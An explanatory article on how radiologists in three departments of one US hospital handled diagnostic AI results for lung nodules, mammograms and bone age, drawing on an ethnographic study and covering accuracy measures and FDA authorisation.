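# How radiologists check, use or set aside diagnostic AI in hospitals

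## What does an AI tool show a radiologist, and how is its accuracy measured?

Radiology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays, ultrasound, computed tomography (CT, which builds cross-sections from many X-ray views) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI, which uses magnetic fields and radio waves). Radiologists are the physicians who read these images and report on them to the doctor who asked for the scan. Many hospitals now also run artificial intelligence (AI) software on the same images to mark suspected tumours, estimate the age of a child's bones or move urgent cases up the queue. Some radiologists check each result against the images, while others dismiss the results or accept them without much thought. Judging whether these responses are right requires knowing what the software shows radiologists and what its accuracy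 figures mean.

### One scan, from the scanner to the signed report

When a doctor orders a chest CT for a patient with a long-standing cough, a technologist positions the patient, runs the scanner and checks that the images are usable. The scanner sends them to the hospital's image archive, and the examination joins the worklist, the queue of unread scans on the radiologists' screens. A radiologist opens the examination, scrolls through what may be several hundred slices, compares them with any older scans and reads the referring doctor's note. The radiologist then dictates and signs a report on what the images show and what that probably means. In a teaching hospital, a resident (a doctor training in the specialty) often drafts the report, and a senior radiologist checks the images again before signing it.

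*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review article, describes the use of AI at nearly every step of the imaging process, from image acquisition through triage and worklist ordering to interpretation and the final report. The radiologist who signs the report is responsible for it, whatever the software contributed. The review treats this final supervision as indispensable, both for legal reasons and for patient safety. The software may highlight a suspicious area on a prostate MRI or give it a risk score, but the radiologist keeps the authority to confirm or override the result. Much of the difficulty with these tools arises because the radiologist must decide whether to sign a report that agrees with a finding they had no part in producing.

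### What appears on the screen

The oldest kind of output is a mark on the image. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software draws a circle, box or outline around a place that may show disease, and the radiologist decides whether it does. The mark is convenient because it shows the radiologist where to look. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed the list of AI devices kept by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator that authorises medical devices for sale. The first radiology entry on the list, from 1998, is a CAD system for mammograms (breast X-rays). Companies still release such products. In September 2026 DeepHealth received FDA clearance for software that detects suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays and shows where they are, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA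 Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026).

Other software gives one score to the whole image, such as the likelihood that a mammogram contains a cancer. If the software doesn't also mark the image, a radiologist who sees nothing wrong has to guess what raised the score. Some products show only a yes or no, based on a cut-off the maker sets for the score. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at the company Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that tools should give a confidence estimate with every result, because no radiologist can know the intricacies of several AI systems at once.

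Measurement software fills a number into the report, such as the volume of a bleed, the diameter of a lung nodule (a small round spot in the lung) or a child's bone age (the age at which a typical child's hand bones look like those on the X-ray). The number is ready for the radiologist to sign off, and checking it properly usually means repeating the measurement. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* classified 1,357 FDA listings, of which 78 (5.7%) were for measurement, quantification or modelling and 780 (57.5%) were for interpreting images or other signals.

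Triage software changes the order of the worklist. According to *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, a survey of products for brain haemorrhage, the FDA's category for it covers software that brings time-sensitive findings forward for review and software that alerts clinicians to them. The radiologist may see only a coloured flag beside a patient's name, but then knows before opening the scan that the software found something in it.

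Many products combine several of these outputs. Some newer software also drafts the report. The review article mentions early chest X-ray systems whose drafts expert raters found clinically acceptable, though only under constrained conditions.

### Before, alongside or after the radiologist's own reading

An AI tool can show a radiologist the same mark at different times. In *The clinician-AI interface*, McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024) call the tool's position in the workflow an underappreciated part of bringing AI into clinics and link it to the question of what the tool should show.

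In the most cautious arrangement, the radiologist reads the scan unaided and forms an opinion before opening the AI result. Because the two opinions are formed separately, the radiologist has a definite disagreement to resolve wherever they differ. This requires a second look at every case. The review article describes a version of this arrangement in breast screening, where the software was used after two human readers had finished. If neither reader saw a reason to call a woman back but the software flagged her images, an arbitrator made the final decision.

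When the tool runs alongside the reading, the radiologist sees its marks from the start. This should be quicker, because the radiologist searches the image and checks the marks in one pass. But the radiologist then has no independent first impression to compare with the software's result.

Triage software analyses scans before anyone has looked at them. Radiologists in Denmark and Kenya told researchers they would like a filter that removes normal scans at this stage, so that senior staff could spend their time on difficult cases. McNamara and her co-authors note that software could even interpret images without any clinician reviewing them. Sorting scans in advance is a drawback for residents in particular because, according to the review article, an alert takes away their chance to look at a scan with no hint of what is in it.

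These arrangements depend on radiologists' habits as well as on the software's design. Unless the software prevents it, a radiologist can open the AI result before looking at the images, even when it is meant to be read afterwards.

### How a network learns, and why its reasons stay hidden

Most current image-reading tools are neural networks. A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A neural network multiplies these numbers by adjustable factors called weights and adds up the products. It then passes the totals through many more layers of similar arithmetic to produce a single number, such as 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

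At first the weights are random, so the network's scores are meaningless. The developer then feeds in thousands of images, each labeled as showing a nodule or not. If an image with a nodule scores 0.3 when it should score near 1, the training program works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have brought the score closer to 1, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. It does this batch by batch, going through the whole collection many times. If all goes well, the network learns to give high scores to images with nodules and low scores to the rest, including images not used in training.

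No one wrote a rule for what a nodule looks like. The network's ability to detect nodules lies in its weights, often millions of them, and no single weight corresponds to anything a radiologist would recognise, such as a ragged edge. The user therefore cannot see why the tool gave a particular result. This is called opacity, and people call such a system a black box.

Electronic records have warned doctors about dangerous drug combinations for decades, using rules written by programmers. Doctors can check these warnings against their own medical knowledge, and they override about half of them, Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine. An unexplained mark on a scan is harder to overrule because the radiologist can't tell from the mark alone whether it is correct. Charles Kahn, who edits the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, told the magazine that either the mark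 is a false alarm or the software has detected something too subtle for the radiologist to see.

The tools that researchers have watched radiologists use also did not learn from being overruled. They were fixed once approved, so if a radiologist dismissed a mark on a harmless scar, the software would mark the scar again at the patient's next visit. This is largely because the FDA authorises a product based on evidence about a particular version, and a network that kept changing its weights in the hospital would drift away from that version.

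The FDA has since loosened this somewhat. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a maker can submit a plan of intended changes with the original application, and then update the model within that plan without applying again each time. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide, reports that 30 of the 295 devices cleared in 2025 had such a plan. Generative AI, which produces text or images, fits the old scheme even less well. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA published a discussion paper in August 2026 on such devices, whose outputs can vary and whose behaviour may change over time.

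### Counting right and wrong calls

A tool that answers yes or no can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. The table uses invented figures for a tool that has checked 1,000 chest scans, where 100 of the patients have a nodule.

| | Nodule present | No nodule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the scan | 90 (true positives) | 180 (false positives) | 270 |
| Tool does not flag it | 10 (false negatives) | 720 (true negatives) | 730 |
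| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that the tool flags, which in the table is 90 of 100, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged, here 720 of 900, or 80%. A radiologist looking at a flagged scan wants to know how likely the flag is to be right. The *positive predictive value* measures this as the share of flagged cases that are truly diseased. Here it is 90 of 270, so two in three flags are false alarms, and that share rises as the disease gets rarer.

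The percentage of correct answers is a poor measure of a tool's performance. This tool classifies about 810 of every 1,000 scans correctly, while one that never flagged anybody would classify about 900 correctly.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on where the maker sets the cut-off. If the tool flags every scan that scores above 0.2 instead of above 0.5, it will catch more nodules and raise more false alarms. To compare tools without choosing a cut-off, researchers use the *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The AUC is the probability that the tool gives a randomly chosen diseased scan a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. If two diseased scans score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the diseased scan scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or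 about 0.83. A tool that scored at random would get 0.5, and one that scored every diseased scan above every healthy one would get 1.

Readers can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms. In one study that the review article describes, 61 readers from 17 countries assessed 360 prostate MRI examinations with and without AI assistance. Assistance raised their AUC from 0.882 to 0.916. At the usual threshold for calling a scan suspicious, their sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. Even with assistance, the readers called about half of the scans without significant cancer suspicious, because that threshold favours catching nearly every cancer. The assisted figures measure radiologists using a tool. A maker's brochure may give figures for the software alone, which don't show how accurate radiologists are when they use it.

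Accuracy figures for software and radiologists can't simply be ranked against each other. Langlotz gives the hypothetical case of a tool that finds 95% of lung nodules while radiologists find 90%. He expects the radiologist to find some of the 5% the tool misses, because people and software make different mistakes.

All of these measures depend on knowing which patients are ill. The labels that developers treat as correct answers, in both training and testing, are called *ground truth*. For a suspected cancer, the label may come from a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a piece of the tissue. For many other findings, it comes from one or more radiologists' interpretation of the same image, and radiologists sometimes disagree.

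### How many such tools there are

The FDA's public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, is meant to identify the AI devices authorised for sale in the United States and is the closest thing to a full count of them. Alshahrani copied the whole list in October 2026 and counted 1,614 authorisations, the latest dated 29 June 2026. Radiology accounted for 1,230, or 76.2%. Across all specialties, yearly authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025.

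The total of 1,614 entries includes repeats, because a new version of a product can get its own entry. The company Aidoc, for example, has 35 entries for six product names. After merging the repeats, Alshahrani counted 1,195 devices, 878 of them in radiology. Many of those never give a radiologist a result to weigh. Of all the entries, 399 fall under the codes for imaging equipment such as CT, MRI and ultrasound machines, where AI typically reduces noise or helps position the patient. Another 86 are triage software. The list also misses some devices, because the FDA compiles it mainly by searching public documents for AI-related terms.

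Authorisation is fairly weak evidence that a device benefits patients. About 96% of the entries went through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* summarises a search for trials of the 1,357 devices cleared by early December 2025. The researchers could link 34 of the devices to a registered prospective trial, meaning one that follows patients forward from the start, and found three that had been evaluated for outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The trials mostly measured accuracy.

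*Artificial intelligence in radiology education* reports that 185 of the 690 radiologists who answered a 2022 European Society of Radiology survey had used AI for diagnosis. *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap* reports a 2024 survey of 232 radiologists in Lombardy, in which 36.2% used AI daily, 38.8% did not, and the remaining quarter were uncertain. Among the users, 30% found AI decisive and 27% found it ineffective.

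## What did radiologists in one hospital do with AI results for lungs, breasts and bone age?

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports observations from three radiology departments of one US hospital. The lung radiologists checked the AI results against the scan and sometimes changed their reading. The radiologists who read mammograms and children's bone ages mostly set the results aside. Observation was needed because surveys record only what radiologists say, and one who calls a tool ineffective may still open its results on every scan.

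### Ten months in the reading rooms

The three authors work at business schools and study how organisations take up new technology. They studied a large teaching hospital in a major US city, which they give the pseudonym Urbanside. They began fieldwork there in January 2019 and spent more than 500 hours on it over ten months, following 40 radiologists in the chest, breast and pediatric imaging departments. All were either licensed doctors or senior fellows (doctors in a further year of training after residency) who had already been offered a permanent post.

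The researchers took detailed notes on more than 1,000 diagnoses. Some were made without AI, for instance because the software was down or the scan came from a satellite site with different equipment. These showed how the radiologists handled doubt on their own. The researchers also held 33 interviews, 12 of them formal and the rest short conversations during work or breaks, and read the technical papers, regulatory filings and vendor documents for the three AI tools.

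An observer can't see how a radiologist weighs up a shadow on a scan, but the radiologists at Urbanside taught as they worked and often explained to students and residents what they saw and what they doubted. Much of the evidence consists of these remarks. Radiologists may sound more deliberate in front of students than they are alone.

In all three departments, the radiologists formed their own opinion before opening the AI result. For the lung and breast tools, this order followed regulatory guidelines. It also let the researchers record the radiologist's first opinion, the AI result and the final report, and see whether the AI result had changed anything.

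All three tools used neural networks and came with published studies reporting high accuracy. None showed its reasoning, so the radiologist saw only a shape on an image or a number in a report. Managers at the same hospital also tested five AI tools in that period, and none met their expectations (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021, *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*).

Lebovitz and colleagues mostly describe the radiologists' habits, backed by individual cases, and give few counts. They write that AI results differed from the radiologists' first opinions in most cases in all three departments, but they give a figure only for bone age. They don't give the share of diagnoses that changed in any department.

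### Lungs

Chest radiologists search CT scans for lung nodules and judge how likely each one is to be cancer. A scan gives them two sets of cross-sections, one with slices five millimetres thick and one with slices one millimetre thick. They can also view the chest from the side or from above and adjust the contrast.

On these images a nodule looks like a small white circle, but so does a lot of healthy tissue and bone, and a single scan may contain hundreds of such circles. The radiologists were often unsure whether a particular spot was a nodule. They also worried about missing nodules, because ribs can hide parts of the lung and the image blurs if the patient moves or doesn't breathe in deeply. They had less trouble judging whether a nodule was dangerous, because they had fairly explicit criteria, such as whether it was larger than five millimetres.

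The radiologists had their own ways of settling these doubts before AI was involved. To tell a nodule from a blood vessel, they scrolled through the neighbouring slices, since a vessel continues from slice to slice while a nodule abruptly disappears. They changed the greyscale of the image (windowing) to bring out differences between tissues. If the patient had an older scan, they looked for the same spot there. Dr. J, for example, was comfortable calling a three-millimetre nodule benign after finding that it had been the same size five years before.

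After this search, the radiologist clicked an icon, and the display jumped to the first AI result, a circle around one spot on the CT image. Sometimes neither the tool nor the radiologist had found anything, and the radiologist signed the report with some relief. Usually their findings differed. Sometimes the tool didn't mark a nodule that the radiologist had identified, but more often it circled spots that the radiologist hadn't picked out. Dr. V wondered how the tool distinguished nodules from other spots.

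The circle showed only a location, so the radiologists went back to the scan. They zoomed in on the marked spot and scrolled back and forth through the tissue around it. They adjusted the contrast to judge the spot's size, shape and density, and checked older scans to see whether it had changed. They had used largely the same techniques in their own search.

Lebovitz and colleagues call this work *AI interrogation practices*, meaning what experts do to relate an AI result to their own judgment. The name is a little misleading, because nobody at Urbanside could question the software. A lung radiologist could check the scan for a nodule where the tool had reported one, but could not see how the tool had reached that result, even after deciding it was right.

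Dr. T, for example, had finished his own reading when the tool marked three possible nodules that he had not flagged. Puzzled, he examined each mark on the CT images, rejected one and added the other two to the patient's report. The study doesn't record what became of those two nodules, so it's impossible to say whether adding them helped the patient.

Radiologists sometimes rejected an AI result after checking it. Dr. F looked at two unexpected marks and quickly recognised them as parts of the bones protruding from the chest, which can resemble nodules. According to Lebovitz and colleagues, radiologists who overruled the tool this way were more confident in their own diagnosis than before they opened the result.

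The extra work took time, but these radiologists thought it was worthwhile. Dr. W, who had come from a hospital without a similar AI tool, called this one "mission-critical". When the AI results for one scan failed to load, Dr. V messaged the CT technician, then phoned, and started on another case while she waited. After she learned that the service was down, she went through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report without the AI results.

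It is less clear how often the AI results changed a diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues write that the lung radiologists "regularly" updated their opinions. Lebovitz's earlier conference paper on the same fieldwork, *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), describes less effect. It is based on just over 500 observed diagnoses and treats the chest and breast radiologists together. Both groups, she writes, paused briefly over the marks, concluded that most were false alarms, and rarely made a meaningful change to the diagnosis. One chest radiologist told her that she always checked the tool but took it "with a grain of salt" because it marked so much that was normal, though once in a while it caught something she had overlooked. The later article quotes only the second half of this remark.

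The two accounts are compatible if the lung radiologists examined each mark carefully but only occasionally changed their minds. The 2022 article covers about twice as many diagnoses and compares the departments more closely, so it is probably the better guide to how the lung radiologists differed from their colleagues. But it would be wrong to conclude that they rewrote half their reports because of the software.

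### Breasts

A breast radiologist at Urbanside typically read the images of more than 100 patients a day, spending an average of less than three minutes on each patient. The main evidence was a mammogram, with four flat and four three-dimensional images showing each breast from the side and from above. Some patients also had an ultrasound.

Early cancers can appear on a mammogram as faint white specks among tissue that ranges from white to dark grey. Dr. C compared the search to looking for "a snowball in a snowstorm". The radiologists zoomed in on one region after another and compared the left breast with the right. Finding an abnormality was hard, but they struggled more to decide whether it was malignant. The signs often conflicted, and colleagues disagreed about the same image.

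In one case Dr. C found a small oval on a patient's mammogram. It had sharp edges and had not changed for several years, and nothing in the patient's history suggested a raised risk. Although all of this pointed to harmless tissue, Dr. C called the patient back for more tests because she felt unable to ignore the spot.

With one click, the radiologist could see the AI tool's results as shapes laid over the mammogram. A star stood for a mass, a triangle for calcifications (tiny flecks of calcium that are sometimes an early sign of cancer) and a plus sign for both. The shapes showed only the type and location of what the software had detected. In the large majority of observed cases, the marks didn't match the radiologist's own reading, usually because the tool had marked more abnormalities than the radiologist had found. Dr. C could not work out why the tool had marked some calcifications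 but not others that looked identical to her.

Up to this point, the breast radiologists worked much as the chest radiologists did, but they then gave the marked place a cursory glance, decided that the mark was a false alarm and moved on. Dr. G called this "blowing it off", and said the tool would pick up every normal scar and harmless calcification. Dr. Z dismissed marks on a mass because she had already seen it in imaging from a couple of years before. The radiologists described the tool as one more step in a day that was already too full, and Dr. L said it wasn't worth her time to evaluate the results. Lebovitz and colleagues count this time pressure among the likely reasons the breast radiologists did not develop the checking seen in the chest department.

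The absence of a mark had no more influence than a mark did. Dr. I explained that if a radiologist was worried about an area, she couldn't call off a biopsy just because the tool hadn't marked it. This is a sensible rule for anyone who has to sign the report, but because radiologists also tended to dismiss extra marks, the software had almost no way to affect a diagnosis. Some radiologists made an exception for very dense breast tissue. Dr. B admitted that the tool detected small calcifications better than she did, but complained that it also marked many unimportant ones.

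Some radiologists didn't always open the results. According to the 2022 article, everyone appeared to display them after forming a first opinion. But in the conference paper, a senior breast radiologist told Lebovitz that she sometimes skipped opening them when she was in a rush, and conceded that this was probably not appropriate. In the same paper, Lebovitz found that senior radiologists were more dismissive of the lung and breast tools, while residents and fellows consulted them more faithfully. The later article reports that junior and senior radiologists used the tools in similar ways. The findings may differ partly because the conference paper's 34 radiologists included eight residents, whereas the later article covered only fully licensed doctors and senior fellows.

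The researchers could not tell whether the breast radiologists were wrong to ignore the marks, because the study had no records of what happened to the patients in the following years. One case suggests that ignoring the tool might lead to extra imaging of benign areas. A colleague of Dr. L had seen something suspicious on a mammogram and asked for more images. When the patient returned a week later, Dr. L opened the original AI result and saw that the tool had not marked the suspicious area. After studying the new images, she judged the area benign.

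If the colleague had trusted the unmarked image, the patient might not have needed a second visit. Recalls at Urbanside often ended in a benign finding. But a missing mark is weak evidence, because most areas of most mammograms have no mark and no cancer. Whether radiologists could safely rely on it depends on how often the tool also left real cancers unmarked, and measuring that requires following patients over time.

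### Bone age

Doctors ask for a bone-age reading when a child's growth or puberty seems delayed, and the result helps them decide whether to prescribe growth hormone injections. A pediatric radiologist at Urbanside might do seven or eight of these readings a day, among 40 to 50 other examinations.

To assess bone age, the radiologist compares one X-ray of the child's hand, fingers and wrist with an atlas, a book of standard hand X-rays with one image for each year of age, and looks for the closest match. A table in the same book shows how much healthy children vary, and the radiologist uses it to judge whether the result is normal for the child's actual age. The radiologists disagreed somewhat about which bones deserved most attention, but they considered the task simple, and one told Lebovitz that anybody with a high-school education could do it.

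The radiologists were also looking forward to having software assess bone age. In 2018, the pediatric department installed a tool that a research institution had developed with the most advanced methods of the time. In published tests, it had agreed with pediatric radiologists on whether a bone age was normal or abnormal in over 95% of cases. The software processed each X-ray before the case reached the radiologist's queue and entered its result in the draft report.

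The bone-age AI gave an age in years and months, with a classification of normal or abnormal. The radiologists worked in whole years, or at most wrote that a child was between two of them, and did not know what to do with a figure such as 11 years and 8 months. The atlas has no picture of a hand at that age, and Dr. D said she would have no answer if anyone asked how she knew it.

In about a third of cases the software's estimate of bone age roughly agreed with the radiologist's, for example 12 years and 2 months against the radiologist's 12 years. In the rest the two differed, and radiologists who had thought the task easy began to doubt themselves. Dr. D wondered whether she knew how to read bone ages at all. She and Dr. A once argued about whether the tool was relying on the wrist bones, which they would have given less weight, and finally agreed that it was "a mystery". The researchers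 learned from published material that the underlying algorithm could map the areas of the X-ray that mattered most to its estimate, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

Dr. D's reading of one boy's X-ray is typical of the cases in the study. She compared the gaps between his finger bones with the atlas and estimated his bone age at between eight and nine years. The software estimated between nine and ten, and closer to ten. She said she would try to find out why, and checked the same X-ray against the same atlas again. She had nothing else to consult, and the second look gave her no new reason to change her mind. She concluded that the software had overestimated and kept her original estimate.

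Lebovitz and colleagues conclude from such cases that the pediatric radiologists rarely took the AI result into account. In a summary of her research, Lebovitz writes that they and the breast radiologists "largely dismissed" the tools' results. The conference paper gives a more mixed picture for bone age. By her count, the pediatric radiologists corrected the software's figure in over 68% of cases, by between one month and two and a half years, and left it in the report in just under a third. A correction of a month or two may be little more than rounding to a whole year, so the 68% overstates how often they seriously disagreed with the tool.

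In the pediatric department the AI result was already in the draft report, so a radiologist who did nothing reported the software's number, whereas a lung or breast radiologist who did nothing about a mark left the report unchanged. Nathan, a pediatric radiologist in the conference paper, thought one child's bone age was 14 but was content to leave the AI's 14 years and 2 months, since the normal variation between children was far larger than two months. His colleague Rita dictated an age of 13 years and 4 months, and when Lebovitz asked about the months, she said she had probably been reporting them since the AI started doing so. In the conference paper's fuller account of the boy of eight or nine, the radiologist says, "Sometimes I change my mind after hearing what the machine says."

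The software had some influence on radiologists in the pediatric department, including on the form of their answers. It may have had little effect on patients, good or bad. Nathan once read a hand as 19 years where the tool gave 17 years and 4 months, a gap of 20 months, but he noted that the verdict was normal either way. A tool's bone ages can differ from the radiologist's in most cases while nearly all the verdicts match, which would fit both the observations at Urbanside and the published 95%.

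### Engaged and unengaged augmentation

All three departments had a radiologist in charge and an AI result on the screen, but radiologists in only one department regularly combined the result with their own knowledge. Lebovitz and colleagues therefore doubt that keeping a person involved is enough to combine human and machine knowledge. Many management writers assume it is when they discuss augmentation, in which AI adds to an expert's abilities, as opposed to automation, in which it replaces the expert.

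They call the chest department's use of AI *engaged augmentation*, meaning that the radiologist weighs the AI result and may change the diagnosis because of it. The radiologist must be able to make some sense of the result and be willing to give up a first opinion, but doesn't have to agree with the AI. Dr. T engaged with the mark he rejected as much as with the two he accepted, since any of the three could have changed his report.

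In *unengaged augmentation*, the radiologist opens the AI result, then ignores or accepts it without weighing it. Lebovitz and colleagues put "augmentation" in quotation marks because, in their view, nothing has been augmented. Hospital records of who opened the tool wouldn't distinguish the two kinds of use, so Dr. T and Dr. G would both appear as users.

The definition covers both ignoring a result and accepting it blindly, but in nearly all the article's cases, radiologists ignored the result. The breast radiologists dismissed marks and the pediatric radiologists overrode ages. The handful of bone ages reported in months came closest to blind acceptance, and Nathan at least had a reason for letting his stand. The study therefore offers good evidence that experienced radiologists may disregard a tool their hospital has bought, but hardly any about the danger that radiologists will follow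 a wrong result because it is on the screen.

This weakens one of the paper's bolder claims, that unengaged use is essentially automation. The claim makes sense for a radiologist who signs whatever the software produces, since the software then makes the diagnosis. But a radiologist who dismisses every mark is still doing the whole job without help, and it takes slightly longer than it did before the hospital bought the tool.

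The two kinds of use are also harder to tell apart in single cases than in the definitions. The article treats Dr. F's quick identification of two marks as bone as interrogation. Dr. Z's rejection of marks on a mass that she remembered from older images is classed as dismissal, although her reason came from the patient's own scans. Dr. D went back to the X-ray and the atlas to look for an explanation of the software's figure, which seems a fair attempt at weighing it, but she counts as unengaged because she had no further evidence to bring in and rarely changed her opinion. The contrast is convincing as a description of what each department did over many months. The article doesn't report whether a second observer, given the same notes, would have sorted the individual cases the same way.

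The tools slowed the work in all three departments, even on simple cases, because the radiologists had to deal with results they couldn't explain. The lung radiologists used the extra minutes to look again at places they might have missed. It is unknown whether this made their diagnoses more accurate, because the researchers had no independent record of which patients had cancer. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that radiologists who routinely change their minds to agree with the software may adopt its errors as well as its correct results, and they do not present interrogation as the ideal way to handle a tool that gives no reasons.

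## Why did the lung radiologists examine the AI results while the others set them aside?

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three factors that may explain why only the chest radiologists at Urbanside regularly examined what the AI had marked: how far the tool reduced radiologists' uncertainty, how much time pressure they worked under, and how rich their other evidence for checking a result was. They leave testing these factors to future research. That caution is warranted because they identified the factors by comparing these same three departments, so the factors would be expected to fit these cases even if they were not the real causes.

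None of the three tools gave reasons for its results, so opacity can't explain why the lung radiologists examined them while the others set them aside. Enthusiasm can't explain it either, because the researchers found no significant difference in attitudes to AI between the departments. The pediatric radiologists, who rarely changed a reading because of their tool, had eagerly agreed to join a study of it across several hospitals.

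### The three factors in each department

| | Lungs (CT) | Breasts (mammogram) | Bone age (hand X-ray) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the tool reduce uncertainty? | Yes, once the radiologist had checked the marks | Rarely | No, it raised doubts about a task that had seemed easy |
| Time pressure | High, but no figure per scan | Extreme, with over 100 patients a day and under three minutes each | High overall, but only seven or eight bone ages a day |
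| Other evidence | Hundreds of slices, adjustable contrast, older scans | Eight images, older mammograms, patient history, sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray and an atlas |
| Usual response to a differing result | Re-examined the marked spot | Glanced at it and dismissed it | Compared the X-ray with the atlas again and kept the first reading |

As an explanation, time pressure fits the breast department best. If a radiologist has three minutes for a patient, spending thirty seconds on a doubtful mark takes up a sixth of that time. The head of the breast section told Lebovitz that she called the place "the gulag". But the chest radiologists were hurried too, and one of them described "a mad rush" to get through the cases at the end of the day. Nobody has published an average time for a chest CT at Urbanside, so it is unclear whether they had more time to spare. Time is a poor explanation for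 the pediatric department, where radiologists read only a handful of bone ages a day and looked again when the software disagreed with them.

The lack of other evidence helps explain why the pediatric radiologists set the AI results aside. Dr. D could only return to the X-ray and the atlas she had just used, so a second look was unlikely to tell her anything new. A lack of evidence doesn't explain why the breast radiologists did the same. They had plenty of evidence and used all of it in their own search, but seldom went back to it to check an AI mark.

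Uncertainty is the only factor that fits what happened in all three departments, but the argument for it is partly circular. Lebovitz and colleagues write that the chest radiologists ended up more certain because they examined the AI results. If so, their lower uncertainty resulted from examining the results and can't also be the original reason they did so.

A non-circular version of this explanation would rest on past experience. Radiologists who have often found something real under a mark have a reason to check the next one. Dr. V gave a similar reason for returning to the lung tool, saying that its occasional real finds always made her want to go back to it. Testing this idea would require counting how often each tool had marked something that the radiologist had missed and later accepted, which no one did at Urbanside.

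### What a second look could settle

The form of the AI result probably matters as much as the amount of evidence around it. A circle on a lung CT means the AI has identified a nodule at that spot. The radiologist can check the spot, for instance by scrolling to see whether the white dot is really a blood vessel. False marks are often quick to explain, as when Dr. F recognised two of them as bone. True marks are rewarding because the radiologist can immediately see a nodule they missed a minute earlier.

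The bone age software gives a single age for the whole hand, such as 9 years and 10 months. A radiologist who would have said eight or nine has no particular spot to check for an error and can only form the same general impression again. Even when the software's age is plainly too high, the radiologist can't tell which bone caused the error. A heatmap might have narrowed the search, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

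Location can't be the whole explanation, because the breast tool also marked exact places. The tools also differed in whether looking at the marked place answered the radiologist's main question. The chest radiologists mainly feared missing a nodule, and their tool marked spots they might have overlooked. The breast radiologists also worried about missing things, but they worried more about whether an abnormality was malignant. Dr. Z said that deciding what to do with a finding "takes much more discerning" than detecting it. A star on a mass she already knew about didn't help her make that decision. The software marked places it had classified as malignant, but it raised so many false alarms that the radiologists had little reason to treat a mark as strong evidence of cancer.

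Gitau, Yaseen and colleagues found a similar problem on a larger scale when they studied chest X-ray work at nine medical sites in Denmark and Kenya. They attribute the low use of AI in radiology largely to a mismatch between what the products offer and the difficulties radiologists face. This competes with opacity as an explanation, because even a tool with fully explained results would be of little use if it didn't address those difficulties.

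Accepting an AI mark may also have had more serious consequences in breast imaging than in lung imaging. Dr. Y remarked that almost everyone has lung nodules, so adding one more small nodule to a report is fairly routine. Accepting a new mark on a mammogram usually means calling the woman back for further tests, which are a physical, emotional and financial burden. The absence of a mark couldn't spare her a biopsy, since Dr. I would not cancel one for that reason. In practice the breast tool could only add recalls, and recalls in that department often ended in a benign finding. The researchers don't compare the departments in this way, but the comparison is consistent with the cases they describe.

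The breast radiologists could weigh a second opinion when it came from a colleague. Lebovitz describes a breast radiologist in training, Kyle, who asked his colleague Lola about a mass that bothered him. She thought it was benign. When he asked why, she told him to zoom in on the 2012 image, where the mass already had the same uniform shape. Kyle hesitated because the mass looked so prominent in the new image, then scrolled through the whole set again and agreed with her.

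Lola's opinion had two advantages over a mark from the software. Kyle had asked for it because he was in doubt, and it came with a reason that he could check. The software produced a result for every patient, including those the radiologist had no doubts about. Lebovitz and colleagues point out that doctors normally consult each other only when they are particularly unsure. Radiologists might therefore examine AI results more carefully if they opened the tool only when they wanted a second opinion, but they would lose the chance for it to catch a cancer that nobody suspected.

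Radiologists and other physicians may rely too much on AI when it points to a specific area of an X-ray, according to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024). So a circle on the image makes checking possible but doesn't guarantee it. The chest radiologists at Urbanside had some protection because they finished their own search before switching on the AI tool. One of them told Lebovitz that if she switched it on early, her eyes went straight to the marks.

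### Habits formed over years

Lebovitz's 2019 paper groups the chest and breast radiologists together, and it is the strongest challenge to the contrast between the departments. She writes that when a mark surprised radiologists in either department, they questioned themselves only mildly and did not question the tool at all, while the pediatric radiologists questioned both themselves and the tool. She attributes the difference to familiarity. The chest and breast departments had used their software for several years and had already formed an opinion of it, while the pediatric department's bone-age tool was new.

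One breast radiologist said that the software "sucks", and another complained that its sensitivity was "over the top" and its specificity "way under". Both parts of the second complaint describe too many false alarms, although Lebovitz misreads the low specificity as meaning that the tool missed too many cancers. She also argues that radiologists formed such opinions early and kept them even though the tools could improve. If she is right, some breast radiologists in 2019 may have been dismissing marks because of how older mammography software had performed.

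Familiarity can't explain why the chest and breast departments differed, since both had used their tools for years. If it mattered, it was through what the radiologists had learned in that time about how often a mark turned out to be useful. There is also less to explain if, as the 2019 account suggests, the two departments differed mainly in how much effort they put into checking.

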